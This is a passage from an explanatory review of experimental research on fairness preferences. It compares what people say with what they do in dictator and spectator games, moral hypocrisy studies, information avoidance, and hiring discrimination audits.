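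Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were egalitarians, 38.1 percent held the merit-based ideal and 18.4 percent were libertarians. The sample was small, so these shares are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. The students also differed in how much they cared about fairness. About 35 percent cared so little that they usually offered nothing, another 35 percent acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the rest compromised.

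The offers alone would have given a misleading picture of what the students thought fair. Only 27 percent of offers were exactly half, well below the estimated share of egalitarians, because many egalitarians kept something extra for themselves. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required. Because students kept extra, the researchers couldn't tell which ideal each student held, though they could estimate how common each ideal was.

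The students might also have picked whichever ideal paid them best each time. When the ideals disagreed, this would have let them justify an average share of 59 percent instead of 50. They claimed 73 percent of the total in those cases and 71 percent when all three ideals called for an equal split, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experiments that let dictators avoid learning what the other person will get test this kind of excuse more directly.

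### Dividing other people's money

A simpler way to remove self-interest is to have an impartial spectator divide money between two other people. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain how spectators choose, because they assume that people mind only inequality between themselves and others, whereas spectators evidently mind inequality between other people too. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe an experiment in which the economist James Konow had students in Los Angeles divide the earnings of pairs of workers. The students mostly split the money in proportion to each worker's performance. Saxena and colleagues' survey respondents likewise rated a proportional split of loan money fairest.

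In a much larger experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Workers on Mechanical Turk first completed some short tasks. The researchers then paired them and provisionally assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Each spectator decided whether to redistribute the money in one real pair, in one of three versions of the experiment:

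- *Luck*: a lottery had decided who got the $6.
- *Merit*: the more productive worker had got it.
- *Efficiency*: a lottery had decided, and each dollar given to one worker cost the other two.

The researchers scored the inequality that each spectator left from 0, for an equal split, to 1, if one worker kept everything. Across the three versions, Americans left 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. Replacing luck with merit raised inequality by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. Making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.01 in the United States and 0.05 in Norway, and neither of these two increases was significant at the usual threshold.

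| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally, *luck* | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally, *merit* | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Split equally, *efficiency* | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Estimated egalitarians | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Estimated meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Estimated libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |

In the costly version, an equal split left each worker with $2 and destroyed the remaining $2, a third of the total. Well over half of the Americans still chose the equal split. Americans and Norwegians differed mainly in how many were egalitarians or libertarians. The share of meritocrats, who accept inequality from merit but not from luck, was about the same in both countries.

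These types are less certain than the choices themselves. Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers never saw the same person reward merit in one case and correct for luck in another. They calculated the share of meritocrats by taking the share of spectators who favored the more productive worker and subtracting the share, in a different group, who favored the lottery winner. They also counted anyone who left the whole $6 with the lottery winner as a libertarian. Some of those spectators may have thought the result fair, but others may just have been reluctant to interfere.

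Spectators' choices also depend on who they are. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) studied American MBA students as spectators. They left more inequality in place than the average American did, whether it came from merit or luck, and were less likely to be strict meritocrats. They also responded far more strongly to the cost of redistribution. If many of them go on to run companies, they may disagree with their employees about what pay is fair.

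Comparisons of countries using the standard games have given mixed results. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that offers in both games are higher in societies where people trade more in markets, but Engel found that dictators give more in less developed countries. The spectator design allows a cleaner comparison, because every spectator faces the same decision and has nothing to gain from it. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) extended this design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries in *Fairness Across the World*.

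The source of inequality again mattered much more than the cost of removing it. Countries disagreed mostly about inequality that came from luck. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Norwegians left the least inequality in place and the Chinese left the most, and the libertarian view was most common in China and India. The meritocratic view was most common in Western countries. Compared with people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, people elsewhere accepted more inequality when it came from luck and less when it came from merit.

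Spectators may still choose differently because they hold different beliefs. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. Spectators who think this way may not see the lottery winner as merely lucky, whatever the experimenters tell them about the lottery.

### Whether the choices are stable

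A preference inferred from a game is useful only if it holds when the game changes slightly. In the usual dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), some dictators could also take money from the other player, and they were less likely to give anything than dictators who couldn't. Engel found no significant effect of such an option across experiments, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed his data and found that the option significantly reduces giving.

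This makes it hard to infer a fixed ranking from people's choices. Suppose a dictator gives $2 when she can only give, but gives nothing when she could also take $5. She could have given $2 or nothing both times, so her choices violate Samuelson's weak axiom. If she had taken money in the second game, she would not have violated it, because taking was impossible in the first. Her behavior makes more sense if, like Erna with the last apple, she cares about what her choice means. Giving nothing is the meanest option in the first game, but it is fairly restrained in the second, where she could have taken money.

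Other details change how much people give. When Hoffman and colleagues hid dictators' decisions even from the experimenters, giving fell by about half. Charness and Gneezy found that telling dictators the recipient's family name raised their average gift from 18 to 27 percent, but names made no difference in the ultimatum game. Grech and colleagues point out that researchers use the name "dictator game" for three procedures. In the first, half the players are dictators. In the second, everyone gives and receives at the same time. In the third, everyone decides, but only half of the decisions take effect. Giving appears to depend on which procedure the experimenter uses.

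Timing can also reverse a choice. Imagine a manager who would rather toss a coin for a $100 bonus between two workers than pay each of them $45, because the coin gives them equal chances. Once the coin has landed, she would rather pay each of them $45. Andreoni and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found this reversal in an experiment. People most often chose equal chances before the luck was resolved and equal outcomes afterwards. If the manager's preference is about who ends up with what, she has contradicted herself. But Andreoni and colleagues favor the explanation that people who reverse their choices are consistently following a rule, such as "treat people equally from where things stand now".

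Someone who watched the manager only before the toss would conclude that she prefers fair lotteries, and someone who watched her only afterwards would conclude that she prefers equal pay. Either observer could design a bonus scheme that she would object to.

The spectator results have held up better. Almås and colleagues recruited another 1,340 spectators for a follow-up and again found a large gap between Americans and Norwegians. Telling workers their provisional earnings, which might have given them something to lose, made almost no difference. In the main experiment, replacing luck with merit increased inequality in every subgroup they examined: conservatives and others, men and women, and people with more and less education. The amount a person gives in a particular game is therefore a fragile measure, while the finding that people treat earned inequality as fairer than inequality due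 to luck is much more robust, though its strength varies by country.

### From the game to ordinary life

Someone who is generous in a dictator game may not be generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several such games with how they behaved when they had a chance to help others outside the games. Those choices explained very little of that behavior, and did no better at explaining what people reported having done in the past.

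Choices in games do correlate with people's political opinions. In Almås and colleagues' study, spectators who had left more inequality between the two workers were more likely to say that society should not aim to equalize incomes, and the relationship was equally strong in both countries. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) found that, in the United States and five European countries, support for taxes and transfers differed widely between people who acted as egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in games.

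Here stated and revealed preferences agree, which is consistent with the weak results for ordinary conduct. A spectator's decision resembles a question about policy, since both are about what other people should get. Helping a stranger takes time or money, and whether someone does it may depend on how busy she is or who is watching. A weak link with everyday generosity doesn't prove that spectators' choices are insincere, but those choices are a poor basis for forecasting how a particular manager will treat her staff.

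Games let experimenters isolate causes. An experimenter can give two groups of people the same $6 to divide, change only the reason one worker has it, and see what difference the reason makes. Records of real salaries don't allow this, because Americans and Norwegians earn their money under different conditions and may disagree about how they got it.

The same control limits how far the results can guide a hiring program. The spectators divided money between two individuals, so their choices, like the answers to Saxena and colleagues' loan survey, can't show which group metric the program should meet. The experimenter also told the spectators whether luck or merit was responsible. In hiring, if group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools, a meritocrat could attribute the gap to merit, since the applicants differ in skill, or to luck, since nobody chooses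 where to be born. Almås and colleagues say researchers still need to learn how people treat accidents of birth such as race, gender and parents' wealth.

A game played only for real money cannot show whether the money changed anyone's answer. Testing that requires a comparison with hypothetical choices, like the one Peng and colleagues proposed.

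## Experiments that compare what people say with what they do

In the cleanest test of whether real money changes people's answers to a fairness question, the answers were almost the same with and without it. People's actions differ more from what they say when they can gain by being unfair.

### Dividing a stranger's salary

Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, surveyed 1,602 American adults in October and November 2022. Each respondent saw at least five pairs of people, described by their gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and monthly earnings. One pair might be a 55-year-old woman with a university degree who works 40 hours a week for $4,100 a month, and a 26-year-old man who left high school early and works 27 hours for $1,100. Respondents moved a slider to divide each pair's combined earnings, $5,200 in this example, as they preferred.

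Half the respondents made these choices hypothetically. The researchers truthfully told the other half that one of the people was real, and that one respondent's choice would determine what this person earned that month. They had hired someone for a month for $500 plus between $0 and $5,200, depending on the choice. Respondents didn't know which person it was, so they had reason to treat every pair as real. When the researchers offered them $5 for identifying the real person, about 5 percent succeeded, no better than guessing.

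The prospect of paying a real person changed people's answers very little. For the five pairs that everyone saw, it changed the average gap between the two people's pay by $8 to $264, and none of these changes was statistically significant. As a share of the money, the changes were at most 1.1 percentage points. The spread of answers was much the same in both groups, so opposite reactions weren't canceling out in the averages. Hufe and Weishaar repeated the comparison within 14 groups of respondents, such as men, women and people earning under $40,000. Two of the 70 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

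A week later, 44 percent of the respondents took a second survey that repeated three of the pairs among new ones. The average correlation between a person's answers in the two weeks was 0.56, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.91, so most people were very consistent and a minority were erratic. But each person's correlation is based on only three pairs. For any single pair, the correlation across respondents was between 0.33 and 0.41, so one answer is a poor guide to what the same person will say a week later. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, individuals also wavered on hard cases.

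The experiment has two main limits. First, with about 800 people in the real-money group and at least five pairs each, a given choice had at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of setting the salary. A respondent who moved $1,000 from one person to the other was therefore moving 25 cents on average. Hufe and Weishaar preferred a small chance of a realistic salary to a large chance of a trivial one, and they leave other combinations to future research. Second, the estimates are imprecise enough that the experiment could have missed a true difference of a few hundred dollars in some pairs.

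The other limit is that nobody could gain from their own answer. The result supports using hypothetical surveys to learn what impartial spectators would do, but it doesn't show that people with a stake will do what they say.

The detail in the questions may have mattered more than the money. Among respondents who made hypothetical choices, only about 2 percent split nearly every pair's earnings equally, and about 9 percent left nearly every pair's earnings unchanged. Almås and colleagues had used a single decision about $6 to class 15 percent of Americans as egalitarians and 29 percent as libertarians. The two studies define these types differently, which may explain part of the gap. But someone who splits $6 equally between two strangers may well want to pay more to a person who works twice the hours, and can show this only if the question mentions hours.

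### Taking the better task

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports part of a well-known series of experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Female students assigned two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task offered a chance to win a prize, and the other was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 students took the task with the prize, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

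In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 students did so, and nine of those ten ended up with the good task. With a fair coin, a result that lopsided in the flippers' favor would happen only about once in a hundred times, so some of them must have ignored the result or flipped again. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that the students who flipped and took the good task rated the morality of their decision at 7.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.6 for those who took it without flipping.

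In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways participants who flipped the coin might have deceived themselves. They might have misread the outcome, for example by not deciding beforehand what each side meant, or they might have known what they did but avoided comparing it with their own standard. The researchers favored the second explanation because the results barely changed when they labeled the sides of the coin, which removed any doubt about the outcome.

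These were small experiments, but Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the procedure with 161 students and Batson's own materials. About 72 percent said that the most moral approach was to flip a coin or use another even-handed method, or simply to give the good task to the other person. About 75 percent took the good task themselves. A camera recorded the coin flips, which makes it possible to separate the 120 students who took it:

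| What the student did | Number of students | Average morality rating, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Took the good task without flipping | 63 | 4.3 |
| Flipped, lost and took it anyway | 16 | 5.1 |
| Flipped, won and took it | 41 | 7.7 |

Most of the students who took the good task without winning it never flipped the coin. Only two people in the whole sample said that taking the good task was the most moral choice. These students knew what they thought was fair but wanted the prize more. The 16 who lost the flip and took the good task anyway are more likely to have deceived themselves, but they were only a tenth of the sample. They also rated themselves only slightly higher than the students who hadn't flipped, and Defever reports significant differences only between the winners and the other two groups.

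Some refinements of the original findings have not replicated. Batson and colleagues had found that people used the coin fairly when they sat in front of a mirror, which supposedly made them compare their conduct with their standards, but only ten people had flipped a coin in front of the mirror. In Defever's study, about 70 percent of the flippers took the good task whether they faced no mirror, one mirror or an array of mirrors. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”* tested the related claim that people forgive selfishness more readily in members of their own group. Its two online experiments, with about 600 Americans each, did not reproduce the original result, though they did find some bias between groups.

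Sie raises a more basic objection. She doubts that taking the good task was wrong, and therefore that the students broke a rule they really held. If two strangers kneel down to help someone pick up her groceries and notice a valuable bracelet on the ground at the same moment, they have an equal claim to it, and tossing a coin seems natural. If one of them arrives first and finds the bracelet alone, offering to toss a coin would be kind, but few people would think it was required. The student who gets to assign the tasks is arguably like the stranger who arrives first, because luck gave her the choice.

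On this reading, the experimenters helped to create the gap. They told the students that most people thought an even-handed method was fairest, and later asked what the most moral approach was. The students may have agreed to a demanding rule that they neither follow in ordinary life nor expect others to follow. A prompt like this can change what people say in a fairness survey without changing what they would accept in practice. This reading doesn't explain the 16 students who agreed to let the coin decide and then ignored it.

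Other experiments compare people who have a stake with people who don't. Konow's study in Los Angeles also included dictators who divided money between themselves and another person, and they kept more than the disinterested students gave to people in the same position. Since both groups made real decisions about earned money, hypothetical answers can't explain the difference.

*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* makes a similar comparison within the same person. Its 61 participants could earn more money by accepting more electric shocks, for themselves in half the trials and for an anonymous person in the other half. At least a week later, they saw the trials involving the other person again and rated how blameworthy it was to choose the more profitable option. Many blamed others for choosing that option despite having chosen it themselves. They may have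 sincerely thought the choice was wrong but wanted the money more. If so, their ratings are better evidence than their choices of what they think is right, although their choices better predict what they will do.

### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid the conflict by not finding out what their choices do to others. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this with a simplified dictator game. In the basic version, the dictator can take $6 and leave the other player $1, or choose $5 for each. Most chose the equal split.

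In another version, the dictator still sees that she will get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but she can't see the other player's payoffs. They may be the same as before or swapped, in which case the option that pays her $6 gives the other player $5, and both of them do best if she takes it. She can click a button to find out for free. A dictator who wanted a fair outcome would click, because she can't otherwise tell which option is fair. But some people take the $6 without looking, and can then tell themselves that it may have been the better option for both players.

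*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, designed so that even the experimenters wouldn't know who had chosen what. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of the participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied the information.

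Some participants may not look at a stranger's payoff because they are clicking through quickly or don't care enough about it, rather than because they want an excuse. *Ignorance by Choice* examines several motives and finds evidence consistent with people seeking excuses so that they can keep a good opinion of themselves.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a further version, which has no hidden information. Two dictators, Alice and Bob, each choose between the unequal and the equal split, and a third person, Cindy, loses out only if both choose the unequal one. Alice's choice matters only when Bob has chosen the unequal split, and then her decision is almost the same as in the basic game, since she can either take the extra dollar or protect Cindy. People in this version were much more likely to choose the unequal split than dictators who decided alone, although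 someone who cared only about the outcome should choose the same way in both.

Marginal Revolution concludes that people reveal their true preferences only when nobody can single them out for blame, and the original paper's subtitle likewise calls the preference for fairness "illusory". But 60 percent of the participants in the meta-analysis chose to look, even though not looking would have given them a free excuse. It is also unclear why a person's choice with an excuse should count as her true preference and her choice without one should not, since both involve real money. The experiments do show that an observer can infer a preference for fairness from one version of the game and selfishness from another, even if the people are the same in both.

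An employer can avoid information in much the same way by using a screening program for years without calculating its pass rates for different groups. His inaction is then weak evidence of what rates he would think fair.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

Self-interest is the best-supported cause of these gaps. When Hufe and Weishaar made the decision real but gave the chooser nothing to gain, the answers hardly changed. Batson and Defever let choosers take the better task for themselves, and about three-quarters or more did, against what most of them said was right. This comparison is indirect because the experiments also differ in their tasks and participants. But self-interested dictators in Konow's experiment also kept more than fairness alone would explain, as did the students in Norway studied by Cappelen and colleagues.

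Raising the stakes also increases self-interested behavior. Sie reports that when poor performance could bring electric shocks, only 30 percent of Batson's participants used the coin, and everyone took the better task. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* distinguishes two motives that could explain such behavior. A person may want only to appear moral, which it calls moral hypocrisy, or she may sincerely intend to be fair but give up when she sees what she would have to sacrifice. Both people would give the same answer in a survey, and an employer or a lender would see the same conduct from both. But the second person might act fairly if it required less sacrifice, in which case her survey answer would be more useful than her record suggests.

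Self-deception also has good support, mainly from the experiments on avoiding information, which cover thousands of people. The coin experiments are weaker evidence because so few participants cheated and the cheaters' high opinion of themselves is harder to reproduce. However, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, checked whether the high morality ratings among flippers came only from those who had won honestly, and found no support for this. Sie reports that participants who cheated with the coin rated themselves at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for those who took the good task without flipping.

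The evidence on social desirability is mixed. When Batson's participants learned that the other person would hear how they had assigned the tasks, 80 percent used the coin, compared with 50 percent otherwise, but they took the good task just as often. In Hufe and Weishaar's survey, people did not divide hypothetical money more equally than real money, as they might have done to look good.

However, Hufe and Weishaar designed their questions to reduce this pressure. Each pair differed in up to six ways, so a respondent who paid a woman less than a man could have been thinking of her hours or her education. It is much harder for an employer to give that kind of explanation when he is asked directly, by telephone, and says he would not hire a black applicant with a drug conviction. Hufe and Weishaar's result is therefore reassuring about detailed comparisons of strangers, but much less so about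 direct questions on race or sex.

Inattention seems to make answers noisier without pushing them in a particular direction. Hufe and Weishaar's respondents spent about as long on hypothetical choices as on those that might have real consequences. Excluding the 28 percent who failed a practice question at the first attempt did not materially change the comparison. One sign that real consequences made people more attentive was that their answers were more consistent between the two weeks. Across all respondents and repeated pairs, the correlation was 0.66 in the real-money group and 0.55 in the hypothetical group, a significant difference. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, the results were 0.57 and 0.54, which did not differ significantly.

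### Choosing an algorithm and rating a human higher

Statements and choices can also differ because people make them at different times. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found this in *Ruled by robots*, where they let people choose who would divide their earnings. The participants, nearly all students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers paired the participants and showed each player both players' tokens. Each player then asked for either a human or an algorithm to redistribute the tokens. If the two disagreed, the computer picked one player's choice at random.

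The human was another participant, who had no stake in the division and was told only to be fair. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany. In the counting task, for example, about 76 percent of them had let a player with 100 tokens keep everything when the partner had none, and about 22 percent had split the tokens equally. In the same situation, the algorithm chose between these options at random, with probabilities matching those percentages.

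Players chose the algorithm about 64 percent of the time. But they later rated the humans' decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction, after adjustment for the tokens they gained or lost. It made no difference whether players got the decision maker they asked for.

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether people chose the algorithm because they feared human bias, and found that the possibility of bias lowered their ratings of decisions but had almost no effect on their choice of decision maker. Everyone first picked a favorite from two paintings. In some sessions the human decision maker could see each player's pick and might have favored people who shared his taste. Players chose the algorithm 63.9 percent of the time in these sessions and 63.3 percent of the time when the picks were secret. They rated the eventual decisions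 about a third of a point lower when the picks were visible.

Part of the algorithm's problem was that it drew separately for each type of token, so it could reward effort for one type and ignore it for another. Thirteen percent of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3 percent of the humans' decisions. Players rated inconsistent decisions 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. They were much more tolerant of decisions that followed a principle other than their own.

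Chugunova and Luhan expect that a more consistent algorithm would be better received, but by their estimates, reducing its error rate to the human level would raise its average fairness rating by only about 0.14 points. The quarter-point advantage for humans already accounts for inconsistency. That advantage is uncertain, because in another version of the analysis, which included more players, the difference in fairness ratings was about half as large and not statistically significant.

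Players may have been consistent in preferring the algorithm beforehand and the human afterwards. They chose before seeing any decisions, when they could judge only the procedure, and rated the results after learning what they had won or lost. A company would install the algorithm if it went by people's choices, but might keep the human if it went by a satisfaction survey. Because the difference is so small, the company would do better to look at the inconsistent decisions, which bothered people far more.

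### Predicting real choices from hypothetical ones

If statements differ from choices in a regular way, a researcher may be able to correct for the difference. Peng and colleagues planned to try this with their workers' votes on bonus schemes, using a method from the economist Douglas Bernheim and his colleagues. They would first fit a formula that predicts real votes from hypothetical ones among workers who had no information about what each scheme would pay. They would then apply it to the hypothetical votes of workers who had this information, to predict how informed workers would really vote.

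Suppose, with invented figures, that the workers without payment information consider several pairs of schemes. For one pair, 70 percent prefer the more equal scheme hypothetically and 60 percent vote for it when the vote counts. For another pair, the figures are 50 and 44 percent. A straight line through these points gives

real share = 0.8 × hypothetical share + 4 points

If 60 percent of the workers with payment information choose an equal scheme in a hypothetical vote, the formula predicts that 52 percent would choose it in a real one. Peng and colleagues could have checked this prediction, because they planned to have 250 workers with the same information cast real votes.

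Their paper reports only the plan for the experiment, and it is unclear whether one group's votes are hypothetical. A table labels them hypothetical, but the text says the actual bonus will be based on them. If these workers believed their votes would count, both groups would be making real choices, and there would be no hypothetical choices to correct.

The method also assumes that the relationship between hypothetical and real votes stays the same when circumstances change. Telling workers what each scheme would pay them could easily change that relationship. A worker who doesn't know this can judge the schemes by little except what seems fair. Once she knows that one scheme would pay her $5 more, she may be tempted to vote for it, especially if the vote counts. A formula fitted to workers who lacked this information would then underestimate self-interest among workers who had it.

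Judging by Hufe and Weishaar's results, the correction for impartial spectators may be close to zero. The answers of people with a stake do need correcting, and the formula for them requires real choices from at least one comparable setting. For a hiring program, that means records of which applicants employers called.

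## Hiring: employers' answers and employers' decisions

Researchers usually collect such records with a *hiring audit*, a field test in which they send employers matched applicants or invented applications that differ in one trait.

### How a hiring audit works

In an in-person audit like the one in Milwaukee, trained testers visit employers and apply for jobs. In a correspondence audit, researchers send only résumés and usually signal race and sex through the applicants' names. In both kinds, researchers assign the trait at random, so on average nothing else differs between the groups. If employers respond differently to the groups, the reason must be the trait or something employers infer from it.

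The usual measure is the *callback rate*, the share of applications an employer answers with an invitation or an offer to talk. Suppose employers call back 30 of 200 white applicants and 24 of 200 similar black applicants. The rates are 15 and 12 percent, so the callback gap is 3 percentage points. A black applicant would have to send five applications for every four a white applicant sends to get the same number of calls. If the rates were 6 and 3 percent, the gap would still be 3 points, but a black applicant would have to send twice as many applications as a white applicant.

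A callback is an early step in hiring. The Milwaukee employers said they had interviewed an average of eight people for their last entry-level opening. An applicant who isn't called back loses a job only if the callback would have led to an offer, but employers can also discriminate after the interview. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that differences between majority and minority applicants are larger at the offer stage than at the callback stage.

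### What the Milwaukee employers said and did

Pager first compared the employers' answers with their callbacks in her dissertation. She and the sociologist Lincoln Quillian published the comparison in 2005 as *Walking the Talk?*, which became the standard citation for the claim that employers don't do what they say.

According to Pager (2002), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, 61.9 percent of employers said they were likely to hire Chad, the hypothetical applicant, when he was white and 61.7 percent when he was black. The testers' results were very different:

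| | Called back without a record | Called back with a record |
|---|---|---|
| White testers | 34% | 17% |
| Black testers | 14% | 5% |

Black men with clean records did slightly worse than white men with a drug conviction.

Subtracting 17 or 5 from 62 does not give the size of the gap, because most of the willing employers said they were "somewhat likely" to hire Chad. In an older study that Pager cites, people took that phrase to mean a probability of about 59 percent, and "very likely" about 87 percent. By those figures, the employers' answers imply that about 40 percent of all the employers would have hired Chad, even if none of the unwilling ones did. That is still far above the callback rates, and a callback should be easier to get than a job.

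Many employers also had no use that week for anyone with the testers' qualifications, so Pager used white testers with clean records as a baseline. White men with a record got half as many callbacks as the baseline group, and black men with a record got about 15 percent as many. For white men, the gap between that 50 percent and the 62 percent of employers who had said they were likely to hire Chad is modest and only marginally significant. The gap for black men, 15 percent against 62 percent, is very large. Even compared with black men with clean records, black men with a record got only about 36 percent as many callbacks.

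So the gap in levels remains, but much of it comes from how employers treated black applicants, and the differences between a telephone question and a real application can't easily explain that part.

### Eleven callbacks

Pager and Quillian also found that employers who said they were likely to hire Chad called back testers with a record at about the same rate as the rest. Seven of the 96 employers who had said they were likely to hire him called back (7.3 percent), as did four of the 60 who had said they were unlikely to (6.7 percent). The correlation between employers' answers and their callbacks was close to zero.

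Brauer and colleagues asked how these numbers would have differed if employers' answers had predicted their conduct. They based their definitions of a moderate and a strong link on earlier research, in which the average correlation between people's attitudes and behavior was about 0.5. They also assumed 13 callbacks in total instead of 11, because they applied callback rates from the whole audit to the willing employers alone.

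| | Callbacks from 96 willing employers | Callbacks from 60 unwilling employers |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 7 (7.3%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| A moderate link | 10 (10.4%) | 3 (5.0%) |
| A strong link | 11 (11.5%) | 2 (3.3%) |

The difference between finding no link and finding a strong one is a handful of telephone calls. Brauer and colleagues calculated that a study of this design would detect a strong link only 22 to 66 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers grouped the employers' answers. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent.

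Brauer and colleagues then estimated that the plausible differences ranged from willing employers calling back 9 percentage points less often than unwilling ones to 8 points more often. The top of that range is just high enough to count as a strong link. With Pager and Quillian's grouping, the chance that willing employers called back more often was 52 percent. But a callback may require more willingness than "somewhat likely" suggests, so they also tried other groupings, such as comparing the "very likely" employers with everyone else. These raised the chance to between 76 and 81 percent.

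These data are too thin to show whether employers meant what they said. Brauer and colleagues put the chance of a strong link at only 3 percent with the original grouping and no more than 16 percent with the others, though they warn against making much of these figures. Other authors have been less careful, including one who wrote in 2017 that the study had "unquestionably demonstrated" the mismatch. The evidence for the gap in levels is not so thin, because it comes from all 350 audits and 177 interviews rather than from eleven calls.

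A weak link between employers' answers and their decisions would also be hard to interpret. Pager points out that the person who answered the telephone may not have reviewed the testers' applications. If so, a firm's answer and its decision may differ because two managers disagreed, not because either was a hypocrite.

### Why the answers were too favorable

Social desirability bias is the most obvious possible explanation, and the law gave employers another reason to sound open-minded. *The mark of a criminal record*, a shorter article on the same audit, explains that Wisconsin employers may consider a past crime only if it closely relates to the duties of the job. However, more than half of the employers told Pager they would not hire an applicant described only as having a criminal record, and over 70 percent ruled out anyone convicted of a property or violent crime. Employers who admitted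 this were probably not hiding a general dislike of ex-offenders, but they may well have been hiding, or failing to notice, that they reacted differently when the ex-offender was black.

Employers also misreported practices that have little moral significance. In the survey, 61 percent said they always checked references and 31 percent said they sometimes did. Pager had set up voicemail boxes for the testers' references, but only four of the 350 employers called one. Most employers who check references do so after an interview, which the testers never reached, but 14 percent claimed to check beforehand. Four is also less than 5 percent of the 85 employers who called a tester back. Pager attributes the discrepancy to poor recall and varying practice rather than deceit. Some of the optimism about Chad could have the same causes.

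Another possibility is that meeting an applicant triggers anxiety or stereotypes that a description over the telephone does not. Decker, Spohn and colleagues (2014) provide some support for this in *Criminal Stigma, Race, Gender, and Employment*. They submitted more than 6,000 online applications and sent testers to apply for 60 jobs in person. Black and Hispanic applicants generally did worse than white ones, and the differences were larger in person. But 60 jobs is a small sample, and employers who take applications in person may differ from those who recruit online.

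Decker and colleagues also surveyed 49 of the employers their testers had visited. These employers said they preferred applicants who had never been in trouble with the law, and they associated time in prison with lateness and not getting along with co-workers. In the field tests, a prison record reduced applicants' chances, particularly in low-skill food service jobs. Employers' answers and decisions were consistent, at least on criminal records.

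People can also behave more fairly than they say they would. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one refused to serve them. When LaPiere later wrote to the owners, more than 90 percent of the 128 who replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. Turning away a polite couple in person is harder than ticking "no" on a form, whereas an employer can reject an applicant by doing nothing. People may behave better or worse than they say depending on which choice is more awkward at the time.

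### Repeated tests of the same firms

Each Milwaukee employer was tested only once, so nobody could tell whether its response reflected a consistent policy or a one-off decision. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, tested the same companies many times. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American firms, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. Every job received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively white name and one distinctively black name.

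Employers contacted 24 percent of all applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent. Earlier audits usually found larger proportional gaps. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased than others.

Firms varied widely around the average. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against black applicants, and expected about one of these at most to be a false positive. They still couldn't rule out that all 108 firms favored white names at least slightly.

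Average callback rates can make hiring look fair to both sexes even when individual firms favor one. Some firms favored men and others favored women, and these differences canceled out, so men and women were equally likely to hear back overall. Clothing stores, for example, tended to favor women.

Location mattered surprisingly little, while industry explained roughly half of the variation between firms. Gaps also varied little with the outside company that supplied a firm's hiring website software, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some firms discriminated more than others.

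### Taste, belief, habit and customers

An employer who dislikes a group and will give up some profit to avoid dealing with its members has what economists call a *taste* for discrimination. An employer who uses group membership to estimate productivity is acting on a *belief*, and this is called statistical discrimination. American law forbids both, but only the first employer wants to treat equally productive people differently.

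One way to tell whether employers are guessing at productivity or simply dislike a group is to give them better information. A reliable credential leaves less to guess about, so it should shrink the hiring gap more if employers are guessing than if they dislike the group.

In one such test, Braun and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. They assigned names, internships, computer skills and other credentials at random. Employers called back about 15 percent of applicants. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for black men than for similar white men, and 1.4 points lower for black women.

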